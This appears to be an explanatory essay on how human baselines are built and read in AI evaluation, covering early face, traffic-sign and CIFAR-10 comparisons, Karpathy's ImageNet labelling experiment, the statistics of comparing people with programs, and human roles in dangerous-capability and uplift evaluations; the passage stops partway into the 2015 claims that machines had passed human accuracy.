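# Human baselines from ImageNet to dangerous-capability evaluations

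## What a human baseline is and how to read one

A human baseline is the measured performance of a stated group of people on a test that an AI system also takes. Researchers use it to interpret the system's score. For example, an error rate of 6% on a set of photographs is hard to interpret without knowing how many mistakes people make on the same photographs. *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) includes a human performance level among its 46 practices for a good AI benchmark, which is a shared set of test items with a fixed way of scoring.

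Some of the best-known claims about AI rest on such comparisons. In 2015 researchers reported that a computer program had surpassed human accuracy on ImageNet, a large test of image recognition. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reported that the company's model Beam scored 52% on a set of virology questions on which experts had scored 21.1%. Each result compares a machine with particular people who worked under particular conditions, rather than with people in general. To interpret such a comparison, a reader needs to know who took the test, how they had trained for it, what time and tools they had, what counted as an error, and how many people and items the researchers measured.

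### The people and their preparation

The people in a human baseline can be almost anyone, from members of the general public to specialists. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind proposal for comparing AI systems with human cognition, recommends testing a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education and reporting what percentage of them a system outperforms. This compares the system with people in general, but it would be of little use on a test of specialist laboratory knowledge, where most of the sample could only guess. For such tests, evaluators use an expert baseline, whose participants they choose for training or experience in the tested field.

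"Expert" is also an imprecise term. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) ask developers to state how many people took part, their fields and qualifications, and how they were recruited. A doctorate in biology may have little bearing on the test questions, and experts from one research group may share the same gaps in knowledge. Readers also need to know which questions each expert answered. On some of the biology tests that Reflection AI ran, the experts had answered only questions in their own specialities, while the models answered every question. Such a baseline measures specialists' performance within their own fields, and no single person could be expected to match it across the whole test.

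People can know a field and still be unfamiliar with the test. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) observed in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* that untrained people most often went wrong because they did not know the right category was on the list. Practice with the test removes errors like these, so a baseline from unpractised people partly measures unfamiliarity. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of judgement in AI research, gave its participants more preparation. It recruited 24 people with research experience directly related to their tasks, then paid each of them to study the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours and write a short literature review before starting.

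### Time, tools and effort

A human baseline depends on how much time and which tools people were given, and by 2026 those tools may include AI. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether language models can build and improve AI agents, had two people attempt each task under a soft limit of four hours and let them use an AI coding assistant. A model that scores below this baseline has therefore done worse than a person with AI help. *TasteVal* let participants use an AI model to write code, but not to design experiments or interpret the results, because the test was meant to measure that judgement.

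Evaluators use "elicitation" to mean the prompts, tools, training, time and incentives that bring out the best performance from a model or a person. They usually apply the term to models, whose scores on the same task can vary widely depending on how a tester prompts and equips them. McCaslin and colleagues also apply it to people. They want reports to state how much time participants were allowed and how much they used, what resources they could consult, and how the organisers motivated them, for instance with bonuses for high scores.

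Burnell and colleagues sensibly ask that people and machines get the same instructions, response format and access to tools. But identical conditions can make a comparison unfair, because designers build most of these tests for models, and a format that suits a program may tire or confuse a person. A reader needs to know whether the researchers put identical conditions or fairness first.

### What counts as an error

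ImageNet shows how much depends on how answers are marked. The dataset held about 14 million photographs by 2014. The yearly contest built on it began in 2010 and used 1,000 categories, many as narrow as a single breed of dog. The organisers found pictures by typing each category's name into image search engines. They paid crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to decide whether each picture contained the object, using a definition of the category. Several workers judged each picture, and the organisers accepted it only when a convincing majority said yes. Russakovsky and colleagues later checked 1,500 of the contest's test images by hand and found five wrong labels.

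That is a low rate, but it covers only one kind of error. The workers answered a yes-or-no question about one category. Nobody listed everything else in the picture, because doing so for more than a million images would have cost too much. Each image therefore has a single recorded label, called the ground truth, which the test treats as the correct answer. If an image labelled "strawberry" also shows an apple, "apple" counts as wrong even though it is a true description.

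The organisers dealt with this by allowing several guesses. Top-1 error is the share of images for which the first guess fails to match the recorded label. Top-5 error is the share for which none of five guesses matches it:

top-5 error = (images with no match among five guesses) / (all images tested)

Under the top-5 rule, a performer can name both the apple and the strawberry without penalty. Someone who cannot tell two similar dog breeds apart can also list both and be marked correct. From 2012 the contest used only top-5 error, because top-1 error had ranked the entries in the same order. But the two measures give different error rates, so a human's top-5 error is not comparable to a machine's top-1 error.

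Some current biology tests are far stricter. In several that Reflection AI used, each question lists four to ten statements, and an answer earns credit only if it picks every correct statement and no incorrect one. Someone with an independent 80% chance of judging each statement correctly would get a six-statement question right only about 26% of the time (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26). An expert can therefore know a good deal and still score low under this rule.

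Researchers also have to turn many people's answers into one number. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives two expert baselines for a test of laboratory troubleshooting, both from the same 19 scientists with doctorates. The median was 42% and the consensus score was 54%. The models in that report scored below both, but a model scoring 48% would have appeared better or worse than experts depending on which baseline its developer reported. *TasteVal* uses the best human attempt at each task as its expert baseline. That score reflects luck as well as skill, and it tends to rise as more people try the task.

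### How many items and how many people

Any test uses a sample of the items it could have used. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as draws from a much larger unseen pool, and asks how far the score on the sample might lie from the score on the pool. For answers that are simply right or wrong, the standard error, which measures this uncertainty, is

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

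where p is the observed share of errors (or of correct answers) and n is the number of items. Suppose a person labels 400 photographs and gets 40 wrong. Then p is 0.10 and the standard error is √(0.10 × 0.90 / 400) = 0.015, or 1.5 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, so it runs from about 7% to 13%. To halve its width, the researchers would need four times as many photographs.

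The formula assumes that the answers are independent. When questions come in groups, the answers are not independent, and the formula makes a score look more certain than it is. Miller found that for one reading test with several questions about each passage, the standard error adjusted for this grouping was about three times the one the formula gives. Most of the 24 benchmarks that Reuel and colleagues examined did not report the statistical significance of their results.

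One person's answers form a group of this kind. The interval of 7% to 13% describes how that person would do on more photographs, not how anyone else would do. Suppose people's long-run error rates vary around the human average with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. As an estimate of that average, the single participant's score has a standard error of about 4.3 points, which combines the 4 points from the choice of person with 1.5 from the choice of photographs. Adding a million photographs would remove almost all of the 1.5, but only adding people can reduce the 4. A researcher with one participant also can't find out that the figure is 4, because it takes at least two people to show any spread. The human figure in the 2015 ImageNet comparison, a top-5 error of 5.1%, came from one person who had labelled 1,500 images.

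### Two performers, the same items

When a person and a program answer the same items, researchers can do better than compare two percentages. Suppose the person gets 40 of 400 photographs wrong (10%) and the program gets 28 of the same 400 wrong (7%). If the two had seen separate sets of photographs, the standard error of the difference would be about 2 points, so the 3-point gap could easily be chance.

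A paired test instead compares the two performers photograph by photograph. It counts only the photographs that one got right and the other got wrong, because the rest don't show which performer is better. Suppose both got the same 20 photographs wrong. That leaves 20 that only the person got wrong and 8 that only the program got wrong. If the two were equally good, each of these 28 photographs would be equally likely to favor either one, and a split at least as uneven as 20 to 8, in either direction, would occur less than 4% of the time, so the program's lead now looks real. If they had shared only 3 errors, the split would have been 37 to 25, which is much weaker evidence even though the two error rates are the same.

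Miller shows that pairing makes a comparison more precise whenever the two performers tend to find the same items hard. In one worked example, with a correlation of 0.5, pairing cuts the variance by a third. People and machines do not always agree on what is hard, but on *AppSci-Bench* the scores of the people and the AI agent rose and fell together across tasks, with a correlation of about 0.81. To run a paired test, a researcher needs the record of each answer, which published averages do not contain. Pairing also does not solve the problem of having a single participant, since the result still applies only to that person and that program.

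### People in dangerous-capability evaluations

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do, or help people do, something that could cause severe harm, such as a biological attack or a cyberattack. Many leading AI companies have committed to running these tests regularly and cite the results in the reports they publish with new models. People take part in the tests in two roles.

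In some evaluations, such as the ImageNet contest, people provide a score to compare with the model's. In others, they use the model. An uplift study compares the performance of people who have access to an AI system with that of a control group who have only ordinary tools, such as internet search. Researchers often assign people to the groups at random so that a difference in results reflects the AI and not the people.

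The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) contains both expert baselines and a comparison of non-experts with and without AI. For its written questions in biology and chemistry, AISI built the expert baselines from people with doctorates or equivalent professional experience. Separately, it asked non-experts to write a plan for a virology experiment. Those with AI had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible plan compared with those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). The success rate rises by a smaller factor than the odds. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, odds 4.7 times as high would mean a success rate of about 54% with AI, or 2.7 times the internet group's rate.

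Neither kind of result can replace the other. A model may answer more questions correctly than experts and still be little help to someone working in a laboratory, who has to know what to ask and then carry out the advice. Reflection AI notes that its own scores do not directly measure whether a model's help improves a user's experimental work.

These evaluations inform decisions about releasing models, so the direction of an error in the baseline matters. If the baseline is too low, because the experts were hurried, poorly paid or working outside their field, the model looks more capable than it is. McCaslin and colleagues warn that this can lead a developer to overstate the risk. A baseline that is too high makes a model look safer, because "below expert level" may then mean only that the model scored below the best of several attempts or the pooled answers of a panel. The same errors can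 affect the control group in an uplift study. If its members give up early, the AI appears to have helped more than it did, and if some of them already know the subject well, the comparison can hide real help.

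## 2009 to 2013: early human scores for faces, traffic signs and small photographs

Before the ImageNet result of 2015, researchers had compared people and programs on several other sets of images. One human baseline came from a crowd of online workers who matched faces, another from a few dozen people who identified traffic signs, and a third from one researcher who sorted tiny photographs over a weekend. All three scores were called human performance or human accuracy, although a program could beat one kind of human score and lose to another on the same test.

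### Faces: ten workers, one answer

Labeled Faces in the Wild, released in 2007, contains 13,233 news photographs of 5,749 people, many of them celebrities. Its main test is to decide whether the two photographs in each of 6,000 pairs show the same person. Kumar, Berg and colleagues published the first human score on this test in *Attribute and Simile Classifiers for Face Verification* (2009), using workers from Mechanical Turk, where the ImageNet organisers also found their labellers.

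Ten workers saw each pair and rated how confident they were that the two faces matched. Kumar and colleagues averaged the ten ratings. They took this procedure from an earlier human baseline by O'Toole and colleagues, who had reported in 2007 that some algorithms surpassed people at matching faces under different lighting.

The result is a pooled baseline, the score of a group's combined answers. This is different from the average accuracy of the individual workers, although Kumar and colleagues described it as an estimate of average human performance. If each worker judged 80% of pairs correctly and their mistakes were independent, at least six of the ten would be right on about 97% of pairs. Pooling helps less in practice because a misleading photograph tends to mislead many people at once, so their mistakes are not independent. The published scores are all pooled, so how much pooling helped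 here is unknown.

The workers took three versions of the test. With the full photographs, their pooled answers were right 99.20% of the time. When the researchers blacked out everything except the face, accuracy fell to 97.53%, which tripled the error rate. When they instead hid the face and left the hair, clothes and background, accuracy was still 94.27%, on a test where guessing would score about 50%.

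The last result shows that the photographs contain strong clues that have nothing to do with faces. Two pictures from the same press conference probably show the same person, and some pairs even had the same background. The 99.20% therefore measures how well people match news photographs, which is an easier task than matching faces. It would be wrong to conclude that the background accounts for 94 of the 99 points, because the face and the background often give the same answer. Kumar and colleagues advised developers to keep their programs from using anything outside the face, and did so with their own, which scored about 85%. (They put the total at 240,000 judgements, although three tests of 60,000 make 180,000. The discrepancy does not change the percentages.)

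The workers had also often seen the celebrities before, whereas the rules barred programs from training on pictures of anyone in the test. Learned-Miller, Huang and colleagues, who included the dataset's curators, called this unfair in their survey *Labeled Faces in the Wild*, but noted that researchers had widely cited the human results as a target.

### Which face score to beat

By 2014 programs were close enough to human performance that it mattered which human score they were compared with. In *DeepFace*, Taigman, Yang and colleagues (2014) presented a Facebook system that reached 97.35%, and described it as closely approaching human performance. The only human score in their results table was the 97.53% for cropped faces. In *Surpassing Human-Level Face Verification Performance on LFW with GaussianFace*, Lu and Tang (2014) reported 98.52% and claimed to have passed human level for the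 first time, also using 97.53% as the human score. In *Deep Learning Face Representation by Joint Identification-Verification*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2014) reached 99.15% and compared it with the higher human score of 99.20%.

The order is easier to see when the scores are converted into wrong answers:

| Performer | Accuracy | Wrong pairs out of 6,000 |
|---|---|---|
| People, full photograph | 99.20% | 48 |
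| Sun and colleagues | 99.15% | 51 |
| Lu and Tang | 98.52% | 89 |
| People, face only | 97.53% | 148 |
| Taigman and colleagues | 97.35% | 159 |
| People, face hidden | 94.27% | 344 |

The program that first "surpassed" people made 40% fewer errors than workers who saw only the face, and almost twice as many as workers who saw the whole photograph. There is a good case for the first comparison because it comes closer to giving people and programs the same information. But in their abstract, Lu and Tang call the workers' 97.53% on cropped faces "human-level performance" without mentioning the cropping, so a reader could easily mistake it for the best human score. Sun and colleagues were clearer, stating that their program had seen only the face while people had seen the whole photograph.

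Some of the gaps are also tiny. DeepFace's score and the human score on cropped images differ by 11 pairs, or 0.18 percentage points. Each score has a standard error of about 0.2 points, so the gap is too small to show which was better.

The result was different on harder photographs. Labeled Faces in the Wild contains only faces that an automatic detector found, which excludes many awkward angles. Blanton, Allen and colleagues (2016), in *A Comparison of Human and Automated Face Verification Accuracy*, used a collection without that filter and again averaged the answers of ten Mechanical Turk workers. People beat both programs tested by a wide margin, but two choices favoured the human score. The researchers discarded the answers of any worker who was right 60% of the time or less, and the better program was not among the strongest of its day, since it had scored below the best published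 results on Labeled Faces in the Wild.

### Traffic signs: the average person and the best of eight

The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB) was a 2011 competition in which programs sorted images of road signs into 43 types. Many of the images were small, dark or blurred because the organisers had cut them from about ten hours of video filmed from a car. The organisers measured human performance at both stages of the competition.

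For the first stage, Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues (2011), in *The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark*, gave 36 people 350 images each, so that together they covered the test set once. This gives an average baseline, the mean of the participants' individual accuracies. Some errors were accidental clicks, which several participants reported they could not undo because the software moved to the next image as soon as they clicked.

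The published human score for this stage, 99.81%, is a misprint. The results table ranks it below a program that scored 98.97%. The participants got 2.61% of speed-limit signs wrong, and these signs make up a third of the images, so those errors alone would lower the overall score to about 99.1%. The scores for all the groups of signs together imply about 98.8%. People finished slightly behind the top two programs, but the printed score would put them ahead of every program.

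*Man vs. Computer* (Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues, 2012) describes the final stage of the traffic sign competition, in which 32 people labelled 400 images each and averaged 98.84%. The organisers recognised that they could not rank these people fairly, because some had been given harder images than others. For someone whose true accuracy is 98.84%, a score on 400 images has a standard error of about half a percentage point, so two equally able people could easily score a point apart.

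They therefore ran a second experiment, in which eight candidates labelled the same 500 images and the best of them went on to label all 12,630 images in the final test set, over several sessions to limit fatigue. This person scored 99.22%. The 500 trial images were separate from the final test, so luck in the trial could not raise the final score. That makes the score a sounder measure of one person's ability than *TasteVal*'s expert baseline, which is the highest of many attempts at the same task. It still comes from the best of only eight people, so someone else could score higher.

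The winning entry, which averaged the outputs of several neural networks, scored 99.46%. Its designers, Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber, wrote in *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (2012) that it "outperforms humans by a factor of two". That is true for the average person, whose error rate was 1.16% compared with the networks' 0.54%. The best individual's error rate was 0.78%, only about 1.4 times the networks' rate.

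Whether a weaker program beats humans depends on the choice of baseline. The public leaderboard of GTSRB lists the average of 98.84% as "Human Performance" and leaves out the best individual. A later program with 98.97% therefore appears above humans, although the best individual made about a quarter fewer errors than it did. *Man vs. Computer*, by the same organisers, instead uses "human performance" to mean the best individual when comparing people with programs.

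The winning networks made about 68 errors and the best individual about 99, mostly on different images. Stallkamp and colleagues also ran paired tests, which few of the other early comparisons did. If the networks and the person had been equally accurate, a gap at least this large would have arisen by chance about 1.4% of the time. More than 70% of the person's errors were on speed-limit signs, typically in images too small to make out the digits. More than 15% of the networks' errors came from a single diamond-shaped sign whose yellow centre was washed out by overexposure. People recognise this type of sign easily by its shape.

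That one sign also illustrates a weakness in the statistics. The dataset contains 30 images of each physical sign, taken as the car approached it, so the 12,630 test images show only about 421 signs. The paired test treats every image as independent evidence, but a person or program that misreads a sign in one image is likely to misread it in others. The 1.4% therefore overstates the strength of the evidence that the networks beat this person. The same test showed the person well ahead of every other program in the final, and those gaps were large enough that the repeated images are unlikely to change the result.

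### Small photographs: one researcher at a keyboard

The third baseline took far less effort. CIFAR-10 is a set of colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten categories such as bird, cat and dog. In 2011 the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy, who would label ImageNet photographs himself three years later, wrote a small program to find out how well a person could classify them. It displayed one image at a time and recorded his choice when he pressed a number key. He got about 94% of 400 images right, according to his *Lessons learned from manually classifying CIFAR-10* (2011). He blamed many of his errors on images that he considered unfair, and captioned a sample of them "CIFAR-10 human accuracy is approximately 94%".

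This baseline comes from one person, Karpathy, who presented it as a weekend exercise. With 400 images, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 92% to 96%, and it applies only to his accuracy.

The best program at the time scored about 80%. Based on the exercise, Karpathy expected further progress to be hard, with perhaps 85 to 90% within reach, mainly because the 50,000 training images seemed too few to cover all the animals, angles and poses in the test. By February 2012 Cireşan and colleagues had reached 88.8%. In 2015 Karpathy added a note to the post calling the prediction "way off", because the best programs by then scored 95%.

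His human score held up much better than his forecast. Labelling the images showed him roughly how many were ambiguous to a person, but not how much a program would learn from the training images. Programs reached 95% by 2015, which lies within the confidence interval around his own 94%, so these figures do not establish that machines had overtaken even him.

### How one group can produce several scores

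The same answers can yield different human baselines. Suppose three people label ten images and score 90%, 80% and 70%. The average baseline is 80% and the best-individual baseline is 90%. A single-person baseline could be any of the three scores, depending on who was recruited. A pooled baseline, taken by majority vote, depends on whether they make the same mistakes. If no two people mislabel the same image, the vote is right on all ten and scores 100%. But if the strongest person mislabels one image, the second person mislabels two others, and the weakest person mislabels those same three, the vote is wrong on all three and scores 70%, below the average.

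A program that scored 85% would beat the average person in this group and lose to the best one, and it might or might not beat the vote. Researchers can use the average to check whether a program does better than a typical participant, and the best individual score to check whether any participant can still do better than the program. A pooled score suits tasks that people would normally decide as a group, or tasks where researchers want the most reliable human answer.

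A study's design limits which of these scores its researchers can report. In the traffic-sign experiment with 32 people, only one person saw each image, so the organisers had no second opinions to pool. Pooling also takes more judgements. Kumar and colleagues needed 60,000 to produce one pooled score for each of 6,000 pairs, while the sign organisers needed only 12,630, one for each image.

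## 2014: two people take the ImageNet test

GoogLeNet, a convolutional neural network (ConvNet) from Google, won the 2014 ImageNet contest with a top-5 error of 6.7% on the 100,000 test images. The winning error had fallen from 28.2% in 2010 to 11.7% in 2013, but the organisers did not know how well a person would do on the same images. Karpathy, who had tested himself on CIFAR-10 three years earlier, was by then at Stanford and shared an office with some of the organisers. Karpathy (2014), in *What I learned from competing against a ConvNet on ImageNet*, explained that the network's score would make sense only when compared with a human's. Russakovsky and colleagues made his experiment a section of the contest paper, and called its two participants annotators A1 (Karpathy) and A2.

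People can do badly on this test even though people labeled its images. The crowd workers who did the labeling answered only yes-or-no questions, while a test-taker has to pick "Border terrier" from 1,000 categories.

### The labelling interface

Karpathy wrote a web page that showed one photograph beside a list of all 1,000 categories, each with its name and 13 example pictures from the training set. Related categories, such as the motor vehicles, were grouped together, and the participant could scroll through the list or search it by typing. The participant then clicked five categories, and Karpathy scored the answer by the contest's top-5 rule.

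The example pictures were necessary because the list includes things few people could picture from the name, such as a dowitcher (a wading bird) and a cuirass (a piece of armour). The search box helped only someone who already knew the right name. Anyone else had to scan the pictures and could miss the right row.

A participant's score depends partly on the design of the labelling interface. Russakovsky and colleagues wrote that the first version of their interfaces was always bad, and generally "completely unusable". They learned this from working with crowd workers and from the test of human accuracy.

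### The search for participants

Before Karpathy became the main participant, he and his colleagues considered using Mechanical Turk workers, and then paying undergraduates. But the task was extremely hard even for labmates who had worked on the contest for some time. Karpathy organised a labelling party for the lab's experts, then made an easier version of the labelling page that used GoogLeNet's predictions to cut the list to about 100 categories. People still overlooked the right category, with error rates as high as 13 to 15%.

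If people had scored well with the shorter list, part of their success would have been due to GoogLeNet, because its predictions determined which categories they saw. The published experiment used the full list.

Karpathy eventually decided that the most efficient way to get close to GoogLeNet's score was to train himself. In *Andrej Karpathy interview*, recorded later for a DeepLearning.AI course, he recalled putting everything else on hold for a week or two. He thought one person was not enough, so he tried to recruit others in the lab, but they were less willing to spend that long on what he called "pretty painstaking work". One more person agreed to label images for a few hours and became A2.

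The 5.1% error that researchers later quoted as human performance came from the person who had designed the test and cared most about the answer. Testing that person was a reasonable way to find out what someone can achieve with great effort, but the result is weak evidence of how a typical person would do. The paper's results leave out the colleagues who scored worse at the labelling party.

### One person ahead of the network, one behind

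Both annotators practised on images from the contest's validation set, a separate collection whose labels the organisers had released. A1 practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500 test images. A2 practised on 100 and labelled 258. (Karpathy's post gives "up to 280" for A2, but the paper's results use 258.)

They averaged about one image a minute. At that pace, A1's test images would have taken 25 hours and the practice images another eight. Karpathy wrote that he enjoyed only about the first 200 images. The two annotators recognised some images at once, but identifying a dog breed or monkey species could take several minutes of close comparison.

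The table compares the two annotators with Karpathy's colleagues and with five people who later tried the public version of his page.

| Participants | Practice images | Test images | Top-5 error | GoogLeNet's error on the same images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 (Karpathy) | 500 | 1,500 | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| A2 | 100 | 258 | 12.0% | 5.8% |
| Lab colleagues, about 100 categories | almost none | not stated | up to 13–15% | not stated |
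| AI Impacts' five volunteers | none | not stated | 11–26% | not stated |

A1 got 76 of the 1,500 images wrong and GoogLeNet got 102 wrong. Both failed on 30 images, A1 alone on 46, and GoogLeNet alone on 72. Russakovsky and colleagues calculated a 2.2% probability that a human lead this large would arise by chance, using a test that ignores that both had labelled the same images. The sample seems to have been representative, because GoogLeNet's error rate on it was almost the same as its 6.7% on the full test set.

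A2 did much worse, with 31 errors to GoogLeNet's 15. Had A2 been the only participant, the paper would have reported that the network made half as many errors as a human.

The gap between the two people was probably not due to luck with the images. They had 204 images in common, and A1 got 11 of them wrong while A2 got 24 wrong. A2 alone missed 19, and A1 alone missed 6. If the two had been equally accurate, a split at least that uneven would have occurred about 1.5% of the time.

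Russakovsky and colleagues concluded that a person needs a lot of training to compete with the network. A comparison of two people cannot establish this, since A1 may also have been more patient or better at telling animals apart. But the kinds of mistakes they made support the conclusion. Overlooking the correct category accounted for 48.8% of A2's errors and 24% of A1's, or about 5.9% and 1.2% of all the images each person labelled. That difference makes up roughly two thirds of the gap between their error rates, and practice with the list of categories should reduce this type of error more than any other.

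Results from complete beginners also support this. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the pace of AI progress, describes five people who used Karpathy's page without training or a time limit. Their error rates ranged from 11% to 26%, with a median of 19%. The five were staff and friends, not a random sample, and the time they spent depended on their patience. Even so, A2's 12.0% error rate is much closer to the best beginner's 11% than to A1's rate.

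### What the paper means by "expert"

Russakovsky and colleagues call both participants "expert annotators", meaning that they had learned to recognise a large portion of the 1,000 categories. The researchers did not select them for knowing about dogs, birds or snakes.

The word is generous even in this narrower sense, especially for A2, who practised on 100 images, which could include at most 100 of the 1,000 categories. A1 practised on 500 images, which could include at most half the categories and probably included about 390 if they were a random sample. Both could also learn from the example pictures during the test, but even A1 started it without having practised on most of the categories.

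Later descriptions made the group of experts sound larger than it was. On the public version of the page, Karpathy wrote that "our best annotators" reached an error of about 5.1% after a lot of training, but only one annotator had done so.

### Counting either person's success

Russakovsky and colleagues also estimated how well people might do in combination by counting an answer on the 204 shared images as correct if either A1 or A2 got it right. Both were wrong on only five images, an error rate of about 2.4%, compared with 4.9% for GoogLeNet on the same images. They called the combined result the performance of an "optimistic" human.

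Choosing between A1's answer and A2's requires knowing the right label, so this figure, unlike the pooled baseline for face matching, depends on seeing the correct answers. The two people also had up to ten different guesses between them, while GoogLeNet had five. A real pair would have to agree on five guesses and would sometimes drop the correct one.

The same generous rule, which counts a success by either member of a pair, produces a similar improvement when GoogLeNet replaces the second person. A1 and GoogLeNet both failed on only 30 of their 1,500 images, an error of 2.0%. The two people's 2.4% error is therefore due in large part to the rule, and does not show that two people have a special advantage when they work together.

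The paper infers from the shared images that people's errors do not overlap strongly. At least one person failed on 30 images, and both failed on only five of them, so most of the errors were not shared. But if their errors had been unrelated, both would have failed on only one or two images. A2 missed 5 of the 11 images that A1 missed and only 19 of the 193 that A1 got right, so some images were evidently hard for both of them.

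The authors judged that two of the five images had wrong labels. Both people got the other three wrong for some other reason. With only five failures in 204 images, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from roughly 1% to 6%, which includes GoogLeNet's 4.9%.

### How the person and the network went wrong

To find out why each had failed, Russakovsky and colleagues went through A1's 76 errors and GoogLeNet's 102 by hand. The main causes were quite different:

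| Cause | A1's errors | GoogLeNet's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Closely similar breeds or species | 28 (37%) | 7 (7%) |
| Not knowing that the category existed | 18 (24%) | none listed |
| Several objects in view | 12 (16%) | 24 (24%) |
| Too few example pictures | 4 (5%) | none listed |
| Small or thin object | 0 | 22 (21%) |
| Photographic filter | 0 | 13 (13%) |
| Abstract depiction | 0 | 6 (6%) |

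The largest group of human errors involved confusing similar dogs, monkeys, snakes or birds, even when the animal was in clear view. Part of this difficulty dates from 2012, when the organisers replaced 90 of the contest's categories with dog breeds to test finer distinctions, bringing the number of breeds to 120. Karpathy became good at recognising them, but they remained a large part of his work. In the later interview he remembered dogs as about a third of ImageNet, though they make up 12% of the contest's categories.

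In another 18 cases A1 did not realise that the correct category was on the list. Once someone pointed it out, the label usually seemed obviously right. Four more errors occurred because the 13 example pictures showed too little variety. If every example of a kelpie, an Australian sheepdog, is black, a participant may reject a brown kelpie.

Both the people and the model had trouble with images that contained several objects. Five guesses were often too few, because many of these images contained far more than five of the contest's categories, with little indication of which one had been recorded as the label. People had a slight advantage because they can sometimes tell which object the photographer meant to show.

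GoogLeNet also failed on images that people found easy. It often missed small or thin objects, such as an ant on the stem of a flower or the sunglasses on a standing person. None of A1's errors came from missing such an object. A person can use the rest of the scene to identify it. For example, a few barely visible feathers near someone's hand probably belong to a quill pen.

The network also had difficulty with photographs whose colours or contrast had been changed with a filter, and with indirect representations of objects, such as a plush toy, a computer-drawn scorpion or the shadow of a child on a swing. It made further errors on extreme close-ups, rotated pictures, collages, and containers that a person could identify by reading the words on them.

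The table leaves 14 of the human errors and 30 of the network's unassigned. Some of these come from the five images with wrong labels, which led to about as many errors for the human as for the network. Many of the network's come from the close-ups and other unusual images.

### Eyesight or unfamiliarity with the test

Very few of A1's errors look like failures of eyesight. Unfamiliarity with the test accounted for 29% of all A1's errors, comprising the 18 overlooked categories and the four cases with too few examples. A person who calls an object by a reasonable name has still seen it, even if a more suitable name was somewhere else on a list of 1,000. The 12 errors on crowded photographs arose largely because only one label was recorded for each photograph.

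The 28 errors on similar animals are harder to classify. Many came from a lack of knowledge. Someone who has never learned how two terriers differ may see both dogs clearly and still not know which is which. A dog judge would presumably have got more of them right. But lack of knowledge doesn't explain all the errors. In the *Andrej Karpathy interview*, Karpathy described images in which a black dog was just a tiny blob. He was guessing among about 20 categories, and "the network just gets it". He thought the network was better at measuring fine differences in fur and texture across many images. It may have extracted more from pictures like these than he could.

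These divisions also depend on judgement. Karpathy helped to sort his own errors with the correct answers in front of him, which makes it easy to recognise a missed category as an oversight. Some errors could also fit under two headings. For example, a person who picks the wrong terrier may have been unable to tell the breeds apart, or may not have noticed that the other breed was on the list.

Still, the contrast with GoogLeNet is too large to come only from how the errors were sorted. At least 41 of the network's errors, or 40%, involved small objects, filters or abstract depictions, while none of A1's errors were attributed to these causes. The error rates of 5.1% for A1 and 6.8% for GoogLeNet therefore reflect different kinds of mistakes. A test with fewer dog breeds and more small or oddly lit objects would have increased the human lead, and one with more breeds could have reversed it.

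### 500 practice images and 1.2 million training images

The person and the network also prepared very differently. GoogLeNet learned from the contest's 1,281,167 labelled training images, with 732 to 1,300 per category. A1 had 500 practice images and the 13 examples shown beside each category name. The network had 56 to 100 times as many examples of each category as A1 could see on the page.

A human participant could not have come close to matching the network's training. Looking at each training image for one second, eight hours a day, would take about 45 days, and by the end the participant would have forgotten much of what they had seen.

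A1, however, had spent his life looking at objects, could read the category names and knew what many of the things were for. GoogLeNet entered the part of the contest that allowed only the organisers' training data, so it had to learn what a chair or a dog looks like from those images alone. A1 needed practice mainly to learn the list of categories and the less familiar animals.

The result therefore compares how well people and programs performed after the preparation each had, and cannot show which learn to recognise objects more efficiently. The comparison is a fair way to decide which should label a large set of photographs, provided the people doing the work would be as well prepared and as patient as A1.

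### The authors' conclusions

Russakovsky and colleagues concluded that a trained person could still outperform the best network, by about 1.7 percentage points. They also expected the human score to improve. With more practice, people would overlook fewer categories, specialists would confuse similar animals less often, and a group might do better than one person because people make different errors.

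A1's error counts suggest how large the gains might be. Without the 18 errors from overlooked categories, his error rate would have fallen from 5.1% to 3.9%. If he had also avoided all 28 errors on similar breeds and species, it would have been 2.0%. Nobody would get every one of those right, so 2.0% is better read as a limit than as a forecast. In a note added to his post in February 2015, Karpathy similarly estimated that a group of very dedicated experts might reach 3% and that about 2% was an optimistic lower bound. "Human accuracy is not a point," he wrote, because error falls with more effort and expertise.

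These estimates came from one person's mistakes, and testing them required more participants. Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues later trained five people for a similar comparison in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (2020).

Russakovsky and colleagues expected the networks to improve as well. They thought the networks' errors on filtered images, rotated images and collages might be fairly easy to fix, and errors on abstract depictions might take longer. They predicted that people would soon need "significant effort, expertise, and time" to beat the best programs. A1's score had already required all three. By the time of Karpathy's note, less than six months after his original post, several groups had reported programs with error rates below 5.1%.

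## 2015: the claim that machines had passed human accuracy

In February 2015 two groups, one at Microsoft and one at Google, reported programs with a lower top-5 error on ImageNet than A1's 5.1%. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, reported 4.94% and put "Surpassing Human-Level Performance" in the title. Days later Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, reported 4.82%. Less than six months earlier, GoogLeNet had won the contest with an error of 6.7%.

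### Six networks against one person

Both papers are mainly about how to train neural networks. In most image networks of the time, each unit passed on positive inputs unchanged and turned negative inputs into zero. He and colleagues let the network learn how much of each negative input to keep. They also worked out starting values that made very deep networks trainable. Ioffe and Szegedy rescaled the inputs to each layer during training to keep their average and spread stable, which let a network reach the same accuracy in a fourteenth of the steps. The comparison with people takes up a few paragraphs of the first paper and two sentences of the second.

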